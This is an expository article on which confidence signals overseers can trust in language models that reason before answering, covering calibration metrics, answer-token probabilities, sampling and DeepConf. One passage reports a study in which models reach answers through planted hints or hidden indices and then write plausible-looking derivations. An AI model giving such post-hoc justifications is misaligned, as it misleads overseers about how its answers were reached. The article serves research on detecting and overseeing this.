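# Which Uncertainty Signals Overseers Can Trust in Models That Reason Before Answering

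## What an uncertainty signal is and how to judge one

An uncertainty signal is a number that accompanies a language model's answer and is meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Overseers need such signals because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Some signals come directly from the probabilities a model uses to pick its next word. Others require asking the model a further question, having it attempt the problem several times, or reading values inside the network. Researchers developed most of these signals on models that answered immediately. Many current models first work through a problem at length, and that extra text changes what each signal measures.

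### Next-token probabilities and reasoning models

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The system then draws a token from this distribution and appends it to the text. Every token therefore has a probability conditional on all the text before it.

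Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. A reasoning model is a language model whose post-training has taught it to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. Its developers rewarded the model for final answers that a program could verify as correct and for putting its reasoning inside a pair of tags, and they used no human-written examples of reasoning. The reward did not depend on how sure the model was of its answer.

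A trace is the text of the intermediate steps from one attempt. Traces can be very long. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed three open models up to 60,000 tokens per attempt.

### Four signals

The *answer-token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its final answer, given all the text before them, including the trace. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of their probabilities. It requires no model runs beyond the one that produced the answer, but it does require access to the token probabilities, which the user of a closed commercial model may not have.

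*Verbalized confidence* is the probability or confidence category that a model states when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Anyone who can read the model's output can use it. Del and colleagues prompt for a number next to the answer and divide it by 100. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also tests seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigns them equally spaced values between 0 and 1.

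*Sampling consistency* is the share of repeated, independent attempts at a question that end in the same answer. A reasoning model produces a full trace for each attempt, so ten attempts take about ten times as much compute as one. Measuring consistency also requires deciding when two answers count as the same. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". For such questions, they use a second language model to group the answers by meaning.

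A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, here correctness, from the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Training a probe requires a set of answers already known to be correct or incorrect, and running it requires access to the network itself. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimate that using a trained probe takes about as much computation as a single ordinary run.

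### One answer, three probabilities

Suppose a reasoning model gets a counting problem. It writes a trace several pages long that ends in 204, then gives 204 as its final answer. "The probability of 204" can refer to more than one probability here.

Given this trace, the model assigns the tokens of "204" a probability of 0.99. This is the answer-token probability, and its height should surprise nobody, since the trace has just concluded that the total is 204 and little remains except to copy it out. (*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, found answer probabilities close to 1 once a model answered again with its earlier reasoning and answer in view.)

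Now let the model start afresh a hundred times. Sixty traces end in 204, twenty-five in 198, and the rest scatter. Over all the traces it might write, then, the model reaches 204 with a probability of about 0.6. Write q for the question, t for a trace and a for the answer:

P(a | q) = Σₜ P(t | q) · P(a | q, t)

The 0.99 is the last factor in one term of this sum, the term for the trace the model wrote. The 0.6 is the whole sum. There are far too many possible traces to compute the sum exactly, so sampling consistency serves as an estimate. Its standard error is about 0.15 with ten attempts and about 0.05 with a hundred.

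Neither 0.99 nor 0.6 gives the probability that 204 is right, because both describe the model's behavior, while the correct total depends on the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from a range of models. When base models reasoned step by step through grade-school word problems, the most common answer often had only a weak plurality but was almost always right. An overseer who treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right would have distrusted many good answers. The same reading could also lead an overseer to trust a wrong answer, since a model that relies on a wrong formula can reach the same wrong total in every attempt.

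The total either is 204 or is not, so this last probability makes sense for someone who faces many similar answers. It is the fraction of answers that are right among all those with 60% agreement on problems of this kind.

### What an overseer does with a signal

The overseer is the person or automated system that decides whether to accept, check or block a model's output. The idea is older than language models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) mentions a diagnostic network that should pass control to a human doctor when its confidence is low.

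The thresholds for accepting, checking or blocking an answer depend on the stakes. Suppose a right answer gains 4 units, accepting a wrong one loses 20, and a check uses 1 and always reveals whether the answer is right. If an answer is right with probability p, accepting it yields 4p − 20(1 − p) on average, checking it yields 4p − 1, and blocking it yields 0. Accepting beats checking when 20(1 − p) is less than 1, so when p is above 0.95, and checking beats blocking when p is above 0.25. The overseer therefore accepts answers above 0.95, blocks those below 0.25 and checks the rest. Lin and colleagues trace such thresholds to Chow's 1970 rule for rejecting doubtful cases.

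The rule works only if the number the overseer uses for p behaves like a probability. An overseer who can check only a fixed number of answers, say four out of ten, just needs the signal to rank the doubtful ones lowest, whatever values it gives them.

### Calibration and discrimination

These two needs correspond to two properties of a signal. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

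P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is always relative to a set of questions. A signal can be well calibrated on trivia but badly calibrated on mathematics, so good calibration on one set isn't enough reason to trust the signal on another.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical scale. Neither property implies the other. The table below shows this with three signals for each of ten invented answers, six right and four wrong.

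| Answer | Outcome | Graded signal | Constant signal | Compressed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

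Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The graded signal's values fall into three bins. At 0.9, four of five answers are right, a gap of 0.1. At 0.6, two of three are right, a gap of 0.067. At 0.2, neither answer is right, a gap of 0.2. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.11.

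The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the graded signal the five answers at 0.9 contribute 4 × 0.01 + 0.81, the three at 0.6 contribute 2 × 0.16 + 0.36, and the two at 0.2 contribute 2 × 0.04. The sum is 1.61 and the score 0.161. Lower is better. (The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that anyone who faces it as a penalty does best, on average, by reporting their true belief.)

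AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Each of the four right answers at 0.9 ranks above three wrong ones and ties with one, for 3.5 points. Each of the two right answers at 0.6 ranks above two wrong ones and ties with one, for 2.5 points. The total is 19 out of 24 points, or 0.79. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

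The same sums for the other two signals, and the overseer's total gain under the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.95, look like this:

| | Graded | Constant | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.11 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.161 | 0.240 | 0.369 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overseer's total gain | 16 | 14 | −56 |

The constant signal always equals the average accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one answer from another. The overseer checks all ten answers, just as they would if they knew only the model's overall success rate. The compressed signal separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but all its values are above 0.95, so an overseer who takes them at face value accepts all ten answers, including the four errors.

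The compressed signal is much easier to repair than the constant one. An overseer who had similar questions with answers already marked right or wrong would notice that 0.99 goes with right answers and 0.96 with wrong ones, relabel the two values as 1 and 0, and gain the full 24 units. Relabeling can't help the constant signal, because it gives every answer the same value. Guo and colleagues compared several general methods for such repairs and found that temperature scaling was most often effective. This method divides all of a model's scores by a single fitted number before the softmax.

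Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues cite, shows how the score combines the two properties. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating cases with different success rates, plus a term that depends only on the average accuracy. For the graded signal, that is 0.014 − 0.093 + 0.240 = 0.161. The constant signal has no penalty and no reward, so its score is 0.240. The compressed signal has the largest possible reward, 0.240, but also a penalty of 0.369, so its score is 0.369 − 0.240 + 0.240 = 0.369.

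ECE needs the most caution of the three measures because it depends on the choice of bins. With two bins instead of ten, the graded signal's ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.07, because overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.6 partly cancel inside one bin. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores best. Del and colleagues prefer AUROC for reasoning models because verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale and sampling consistency can take only a few values when there are few attempts. That is a fair reason to compare signals by AUROC, but an overseer can't use AUROC alone to decide where to set a threshold.

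### Early evidence on token probabilities

Much of the early optimism about token probabilities goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. The question format also mattered, because without visible options, probability spreads over paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

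Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models would be calibrated. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, simply lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of text, and pre-training tends to find improvements that easy. Post-training optimizes for other goals. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them gains from guessing.

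OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the effect in a leading model. The pre-trained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, but post-training weakened this considerably. Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in their own post-trained models, where a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer open models. Post-training together with the chat format raised both accuracy and ECE in all six, with an average ECE increase of 0.158. The increase varied widely. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In these multiple-choice tests, both Kadavath and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probability of the answer letter straight after the question,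 before the model had written any reasoning.

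## Why the probability of the answer stops measuring confidence

In those multiple-choice tests, the model answered without reasoning first, so the probability of the answer letter was also the model's overall probability of that answer. A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers. It still assigns a probability to the tokens of its answer, but that probability covers only the step from the trace to the answer, which is the easiest part of the work.

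### Where the uncertainty goes

The model's overall probability of an answer averages over all the traces it might write, weighted by how likely each one is. A single run shows only P(a | q, t), the probability of the answer given the question and one trace. In the counting problem, 60% of traces end in 204 and 25% in 198. Suppose three other totals get 5% each, and the model always assigns 0.99 to the total its trace reached. The displayed probability is then 0.99 in every run, whatever the total, while the overall probability of 204 is about 0.6.

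The gap arises because the two averages use the probabilities of different answers. Averaging the probability of 204 over all traces, including those that ended in 198, gives back 0.6. Averaging the probability of whatever answer each trace reached gives 0.99, because each probability is then measured after a trace that already reached that answer.

Entropy makes the loss exact. It measures how unpredictable an outcome is, on a scale where a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and it splits into two parts:

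H(A | q) = H(A | q, T) + I(A; T | q)

The left side measures how unpredictable the answer A is before the model starts writing. The first term on the right is the average unpredictability that remains once the trace T is complete, and the second is how much the trace reveals about the answer. With the shares above, the total is about 1.6 bits, and only about 0.1 remains after the trace. The other 1.5 bits come from which trace the model happens to write, and the answer-token probability does not reflect them. A model that answers immediately has no trace, so all its uncertainty stays in the answer tokens.

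Suppose 204 is correct, so 60% of attempts are right. As before, a right answer gains 4 units, accepting a wrong one loses 20, and a check uses 1. An overseer who treats 0.99 as the chance that each answer is right accepts every attempt and loses an average of 5.6 units per attempt (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 20). Checking every attempt would gain an average of 1.4 units (0.6 × 4 − 1).

(Even without a trace, a token probability describes the model's next words and need not match the chance of anything in the world. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin and reply only with the result. Both gave "heads" a probability of almost exactly 1.)

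### How much the answer tokens still reveal

If a trace ended undecided between 204 and 198, the answer-token probability would not be close to 1, but traces seldom end that way. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts the sentences in a trace at which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Traces contain eight such sentences on average, and about 87% of the time they all give the same answer, so the model has usually written its answer several times before it gives the final one.

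Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven text models the MMLU questions twice, once for an immediate letter and once for a letter after at least three steps of reasoning. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen option rose in all seven models. It rose more when the option was wrong, perhaps partly because right answers started higher and had less room to rise. ECE rose in five models, including from 0.11 to 0.28 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 in GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.18 in GPT-4o-mini.

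The more telling comparison covers only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so accuracy is identical and only the probabilities can differ. On these questions, ECE rose in all seven models, though only from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o, the strongest. The reasoning itself therefore made the models more confident in answers they would have given anyway.

The probability of the answer after reasoning still carries some information about whether the answer is right. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probability of the answer letter after reasoning for 24,500 GPT-4o answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It averaged 91.7% for right answers and 87.1% for wrong ones, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A gap that size is detectable in a large sample but too small to reliably separate individual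 right answers from wrong ones.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, tested nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on samples balanced so that half the answers were right. On such a sample, a signal that always equals 1 has an ECE of 0.5. The answer-token probability was nearly as badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.484 on grade-school word problems and 0.437 on harder mathematics. Its AUROC was 0.61 on the easier problems and 0.74 on the harder ones, so it ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, even though nearly all its values were close to 1.

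### Tests on models that read images

*The Cost of Reasoning*, by Welch, Konuk and Smith, is the most detailed study of the problem and covers models that take images as well as text. The study ran four open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with and without a prompt to reason step by step. It also compared the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a reasoning model that its developers trained from the same base. The questions came from four datasets. OK-VQA requires general knowledge about what a picture shows, MathVista requires mathematics on diagrams and charts, and MMMU-Pro has expert-level questions, here presented entirely as images. Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog and serves as a control because reasoning hardly helps with it.

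Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. Imagine an overseer who discards the least confident answers first and tracks the error rate as more and more answers go. Discarding answers at random gives one curve, and an ideal order that removes every wrong answer first gives another. The ratio is

PRR = (area between the signal's curve and the random curve) / (area between the ideal curve and the random curve)

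A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one that tends to discard right answers before wrong ones scores below 0. The ideal curve depends on the same set of errors, so the ratio is largely independent of the model's accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and the ratio for its answer-token probability.

| Dataset | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Reasoning model |
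|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3%, 0.710 | 76.2%, 0.231 | 77.2%, 0.120 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9%, 0.525 | 52.1%, 0.241 | 56.0%, 0.110 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.1%, 0.450 | 46.0%, 0.123 | 56.6%, 0.357 |
| MathVista | 63.6%, 0.432 | 70.4%, 0.219 | 80.3%, 0.011 |

On MathVista the reasoning model was right far more often, but its answer-token probability ranked answers no better than chance. This could be partly because the better model had fixed its detectable errors and kept the subtle ones. That doesn't explain the result on the pet photographs, where accuracy barely changed but the ratio still fell from 0.710 to 0.120. The drop wasn't limited to the Qwen models. When the 9-billion-parameter InternVL3 was prompted to reason on MathVista, its ratio fell from 0.747 to 0.153, while its accuracy stayed at about 63%.

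An overseer could easily miss the deterioration because another measure improved as the ranking collapsed. Welch and colleagues also computed the chance that an overseer accepts a wrong answer, averaged over all possible thresholds. On MathVista, it fell from 0.143 to 0.104. The reasoning model makes fewer errors, so the overseer accepts fewer of them, even though the signal no longer helps to catch them.

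### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As a reasoning trace converges on a conclusion, its text makes the answer tokens more predictable, so their probability reflects agreement with the trace, whether or not the trace is right. In one example, the model answers 3 inches when the correct length is 2. Its probability for 3 rises as the trace proceeds and ends higher than it was without any reasoning. Images may worsen the problem, because a trace can commit to one reading of an ambiguous picture.

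The researchers prompted the ordinary Qwen3-VL to reason on MathVista and cut its traces at successive points. At each cut, they added the tag that opens an answer and measured how far the probability of the model's final answer had moved from its probability without reasoning. The probability rose by nearly the same amount whether the final answer was right or wrong.

The ranking got worse because the probabilities rose by different amounts, for reasons unrelated to correctness. For example, a wrong answer might gain 0.5 while a right one gains 0.1. If every answer's probability had risen by 0.2, the order would have stayed the same. Repairs such as temperature scaling are therefore unlikely to help much, because they can lower inflated probabilities but can't recover the lost order.

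The number of times a trace mentions the answer is one source of such variation. Across the datasets and the models prompted to reason, answer-token probability tended to be higher when the trace mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Trace length can't explain this inflation, because longer traces tended to have lower probabilities.

### Hiding the answer in the trace

A correlation with mentions could have other causes. For example, models may repeat an answer more often when the question is easy for them. Welch and colleagues therefore intervened on the traces. They took the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, prompted to reason on OK-VQA, and kept the 3,900 questions for which the final answer also appeared in the trace. They masked every exact occurrence of that answer in the trace, then recomputed the probability of the unchanged final answer with the masked trace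 as context. Because the answers and their accuracy stay the same, any change in the ranking must come from the probabilities. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. They later repeated the procedure on MathVista.

| Prediction rejection ratio of the answer-token probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
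| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer reversed 94% of the drop that reasoning had caused, while random masking reversed about a fifth. This is good evidence that copying was the main problem there. When the answer is hidden, the model has to work it out again from the picture and the remaining text, so its probability reflects how strongly they support it.

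The result on mathematics is much weaker. Masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and random masking made the ranking worse than chance. Welch and colleagues suspect that masking removes tokens the solution depends on. Two other problems seem likely. A masked "204" after "12 × 17 =" is still easy to fill in, so the trace still reveals the answer. And a short numerical answer such as "2" can occur in a trace for unrelated reasons, so masking it can also hide parts of the working.

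The masking test is also weak evidence about long reasoning. It used a model prompted to reason, whose traces on OK-VQA average 49 tokens, roughly two sentences. It did not cover the reasoning model's traces on MathVista, which average almost 1,400 tokens. Copying probably matters at least as much when a trace states its answer eight times, but the test doesn't show that, or how much of the loss in a long trace would remain if every mention of the answer were masked.

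### An exception on expert-level questions

One measure built from the same probabilities improved with reasoning. To compute it, Welch and colleagues drew ten complete attempts per question and averaged the negative logarithm of each attempt's answer probability:

H = −(1/K) Σₖ log P(aₖ | q, tₖ), with K = 10

On MMMU-Pro, the rejection ratio of this multiple-sample entropy rose from 0.447 in the ordinary Qwen3-VL to 0.556 in the reasoning model, where it exceeded the ratio for sampling consistency. But prompting the ordinary model to reason lowered the entropy's ratio to 0.315. On MathVista, the ratio fell from 0.440 in the ordinary model to 0.036 in the reasoning model.

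The formula doesn't measure disagreement between attempts. Ten attempts that end in ten different answers, each with a probability of 0.99, give the same low entropy as ten that agree. The measure can work only if at least some traces leave the answer uncertain. This may happen on MMMU-Pro, where the questions are hard and the reasoning model still gets over 40% of them wrong. The single-attempt probability also performed better on this dataset than on the others, at 0.357. If this explanation is right, answer-token probabilities keep some of their value wherever traces often leave the answer uncertain, and an overseer would have to check this for each kind of question.

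### Reading the probability earlier

If an overseer reads the probability before the trace begins because the end is too late, they learn how likely the model is to give an answer without reasoning. This differs from the sum over traces, which is how likely the model is to give that answer after reasoning. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two. On the counting problem, a model might give 204 a probability of 0.1 when it answers immediately and still reach it in 60% of its traces.

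Nakkiran and colleagues argue that on hard problems, a model usually can't predict its final answer before it finishes reasoning. For base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a small add-on to predict, directly from a grade-school word problem, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Where the add-on did this well, the model was also well calibrated. When the model reasons step by step, the add-on has to predict the results of that reasoning without doing it. Reasoning is most useful on the questions where its outcome is hardest to foresee, so a prediction made before reasoning fails where an overseer would most want it.

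Another option is to examine the model's answer partway through its reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual technique, which is to cut the trace after each step, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete it. This yields a series of provisional answers, whose probabilities can be measured in the same way.

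Let Mᵢ be the chance that the finished trace will end in 204, given its first i steps. M₀ is 0.6, and the last value is near 1 or near 0. At each step, the expected next value equals the current one, because Mᵢ already accounts for any change that the steps so far make predictable. Mᵢ does not measure the probability that 204 is correct at any step. Early in the trace it reflects little of the work in that trace, and by the end it reflects little of what other traces would have concluded.

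A forced answer is also only a proxy for Mᵢ, since it shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that point. Halfway through a long addition, the forced answer may look uncertain even if every continuation leads to the same total. Taking the reading later doesn't solve the problem either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured option probabilities at a checkpoint within or after the trace and found them only weakly related to correctness.

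High confidence early in a trace can even be a warning sign. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that reach an answer through a shortcut and then write a plausible derivation for it. In one setting, the prompt to a 3-billion-parameter model attributed an answer to a Stanford professor. In another, they trained the model on mathematics problems whose index number was secretly the answer. They counted an answer as a shortcut if the model got the problem right with the hint and wrong without it.

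The entropy of the model's distribution over answers, measured after every step of the trace, is low once the model has settled on an answer. The model tended to settle early in shortcut traces and to grow confident gradually in honest derivations. The resulting score separated the two kinds of trace with an AUROC of 0.78 for the professor's hint and 0.87 for the hidden index numbers, but only 0.64 and 0.77 on programming problems.

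These shortcut answers were correct because the hints were correct. The researchers could therefore use the early probability to learn something about how the model got its answer, but not whether the answer was right. Even that inference depended on the questions being hard, as Zhang and colleagues had selected them to be. On an easy question, a model may settle early because it knows the answer, so an overseer who treats early confidence as suspicious needs an independent estimate of the question's difficulty.

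### Approximating the sum

The remaining option is to estimate the sum over traces itself, which Li and colleagues tried to do from a single attempt. Their method starts at the answer tokens and uses the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, to find the tokens that most influenced the answer, keeping at most ten. It then swaps these one at a time for alternatives that the model had given a probability above 0.01, and adds up the probability of the answer over the resulting variants, about seven per question.

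ECE fell from 0.484 to 0.336 on the grade-school problems and from 0.437 to 0.258 on the harder mathematics. AUROC barely changed on the grade-school problems (0.607 to 0.613) and dropped on the harder ones (0.739 to 0.695). The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks, because when half the answers in a sample are right, almost any method that lowers the numbers from near 1 toward 0.5 will reduce ECE. It is not surprising that ranking didn't improve, since changing single tokens produces traces similar to the original, whereas most of the uncertainty in the counting problem lies between traces that reach 204 and 198 by different reasoning.

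Covering those routes requires independent attempts. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes sampling several complete traces, stopping each at the end of its reasoning, and averaging the probabilities of each answer across traces. An answer can then get the highest average because many traces support it, even if no single trace is likely. In principle, averaging probabilities is less noisy than counting final answers, since a trace that leaves both 204 and 198 plausible contributes to both. But the gain is small when each trace makes one answer almost certain. With the numbers from the counting problem, averaging reduces the variance of the estimate by about 3%, and the result is practically the share of attempts that end in 204.

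## What token probabilities and length across the whole trace add

The uncertainty missing from the answer tokens is still present in the trace, where the system drew each token from alternatives that could have led elsewhere. An overseer with access to every token's probability could try to recover it there. But most of the uncertainty in a trace concerns wording:

H(T | q) = I(A; T | q) + H(T | q, A)

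The left side is the unpredictability of the trace. The first term on the right is how much the trace reveals about the answer, about 1.5 bits in the counting problem. The second term is the unpredictability that remains once the answer is known, such as whether a sentence begins with "so" or "therefore". If each token contributed 0.3 bits on average, a 4,000-token trace would contain 1,200 bits, of which only about 1.5 would concern the answer.

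### Finding the weakest stretch of a trace

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known method for this, DeepConf, in *Deep Think with Confidence*. It first computes a confidence for each position i in the trace from the k most likely tokens there:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j), for j = 1 to k

This number is large when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. The other candidates then get tiny probabilities, which produce large terms that dominate the average. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.7.

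DeepConf then averages these values over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. It uses the lowest window average as the trace's score, because an average over the whole trace could hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. One variant averages the lowest tenth of the windows, and another uses only the last 2,048 tokens.

The scores then feed into a vote among many traces for the same question:

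1. Generate the traces, for example 512 of them, and score each one.
2. Keep the highest-scoring 10% or 90%.
3. For each answer, add up the scores of the remaining traces that reached it, and return the answer with the highest total.

An online version saves computation by stopping low-scoring traces early. It runs 16 traces to the end, derives a threshold from their scores, and stops any later trace as soon as a window's score falls below that threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the budget runs out.

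On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B got 91.8% right in single attempts and 97.0% with a majority vote over 512 traces. Counting only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings raised this to 99.9%. The same filter raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 82.3% to 87.4% on AIME 2025 and from 69.6% to 83.9% on the HMMT 2025 contest. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the online version used 84.7% fewer tokens than the full vote and was slightly more accurate.

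These gains came from discarding traces. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence never improved accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, also tested weighting, with eight traces per question, and found no weighted vote significantly better than a plain majority in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Discarding traces can also lower accuracy. The filter that raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on AIME from 97.0% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30, lowered its score on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%.

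### Controlling for length

A low minimum could result from a trace's length rather than a breakdown in its reasoning, because a longer trace has more windows and so more chances of a low one. Mallappa (2026) tested this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* with 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems, 200 from the competition set MATH500 and 300 from the grade-school set GSM8K. One reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated all the traces.

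The audit compares right and wrong traces only within the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect the result. To control for length as well, Mallappa subtracts the problem's average from each trace's score s and log length ℓ, then fits a single slope b across all problems to predict s from ℓ. The remainder, s − bℓ, is the part of the score that length does not explain. If it still ranks right traces above wrong ones, the score adds information beyond the token count.

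| AUROC within problems | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

With length removed, the score did no better than chance. Length alone beat the score on MATH500 and matched it on GSM8K. The amount of rapid token-to-token fluctuation remained slightly informative on both sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but adding it to length did not improve the ranking. A trained detector that weighs fluctuations at different speeds kept an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K but only 0.509 on MATH500.

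The lowest window average depends on trace length because confidence drifts slowly. Low confidence persists over long stretches of real traces, so averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove it. If confidence varied independently from token to token, that averaging would shrink the variation by a factor of about 45, and the minimum would hardly depend on length. Mallappa checked this inside individual MATH500 traces. As the part examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74, compared with only 0.15 after the same tokens' confidence values were randomly shuffled.

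Removing the effect of length is a strict test. If a model becomes less confident and writes more when it struggles with a problem, the regression attributes the shared effect to length. The score may still respond to the struggle, but an overseer who already has the token count learns nothing more from it.

It is uncertain how far this extends beyond the one small model. Many of its traces were shorter than a single window (44% of those with an answer on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K), so their "lowest window" was their average confidence. Only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong traces, and the 95% interval around 0.486 runs from 0.372 to 0.607. Filtering also didn't help the vote on MATH500, but there was little room for improvement. The majority was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one trace was right on 92.5%, so even perfect selection would have gotten only one more problem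 right. DeepConf's largest gains came with bigger models, harder problems and far more traces.

There is also direct evidence that the value of token confidence depends on the model. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading, confidence values barely separated right traces from wrong ones in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but separated them much better in a 7-billion-parameter one. But confidence isn't always more useful in a larger model. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had a language model grade the quality of reasoning in confident traces. When they narrowed the selection from the most confident half to the most confident tenth, the average grade rose from 85.7 to 88.5 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but fell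 from 81.5 to 69.7 in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning.

### Why length predicts errors

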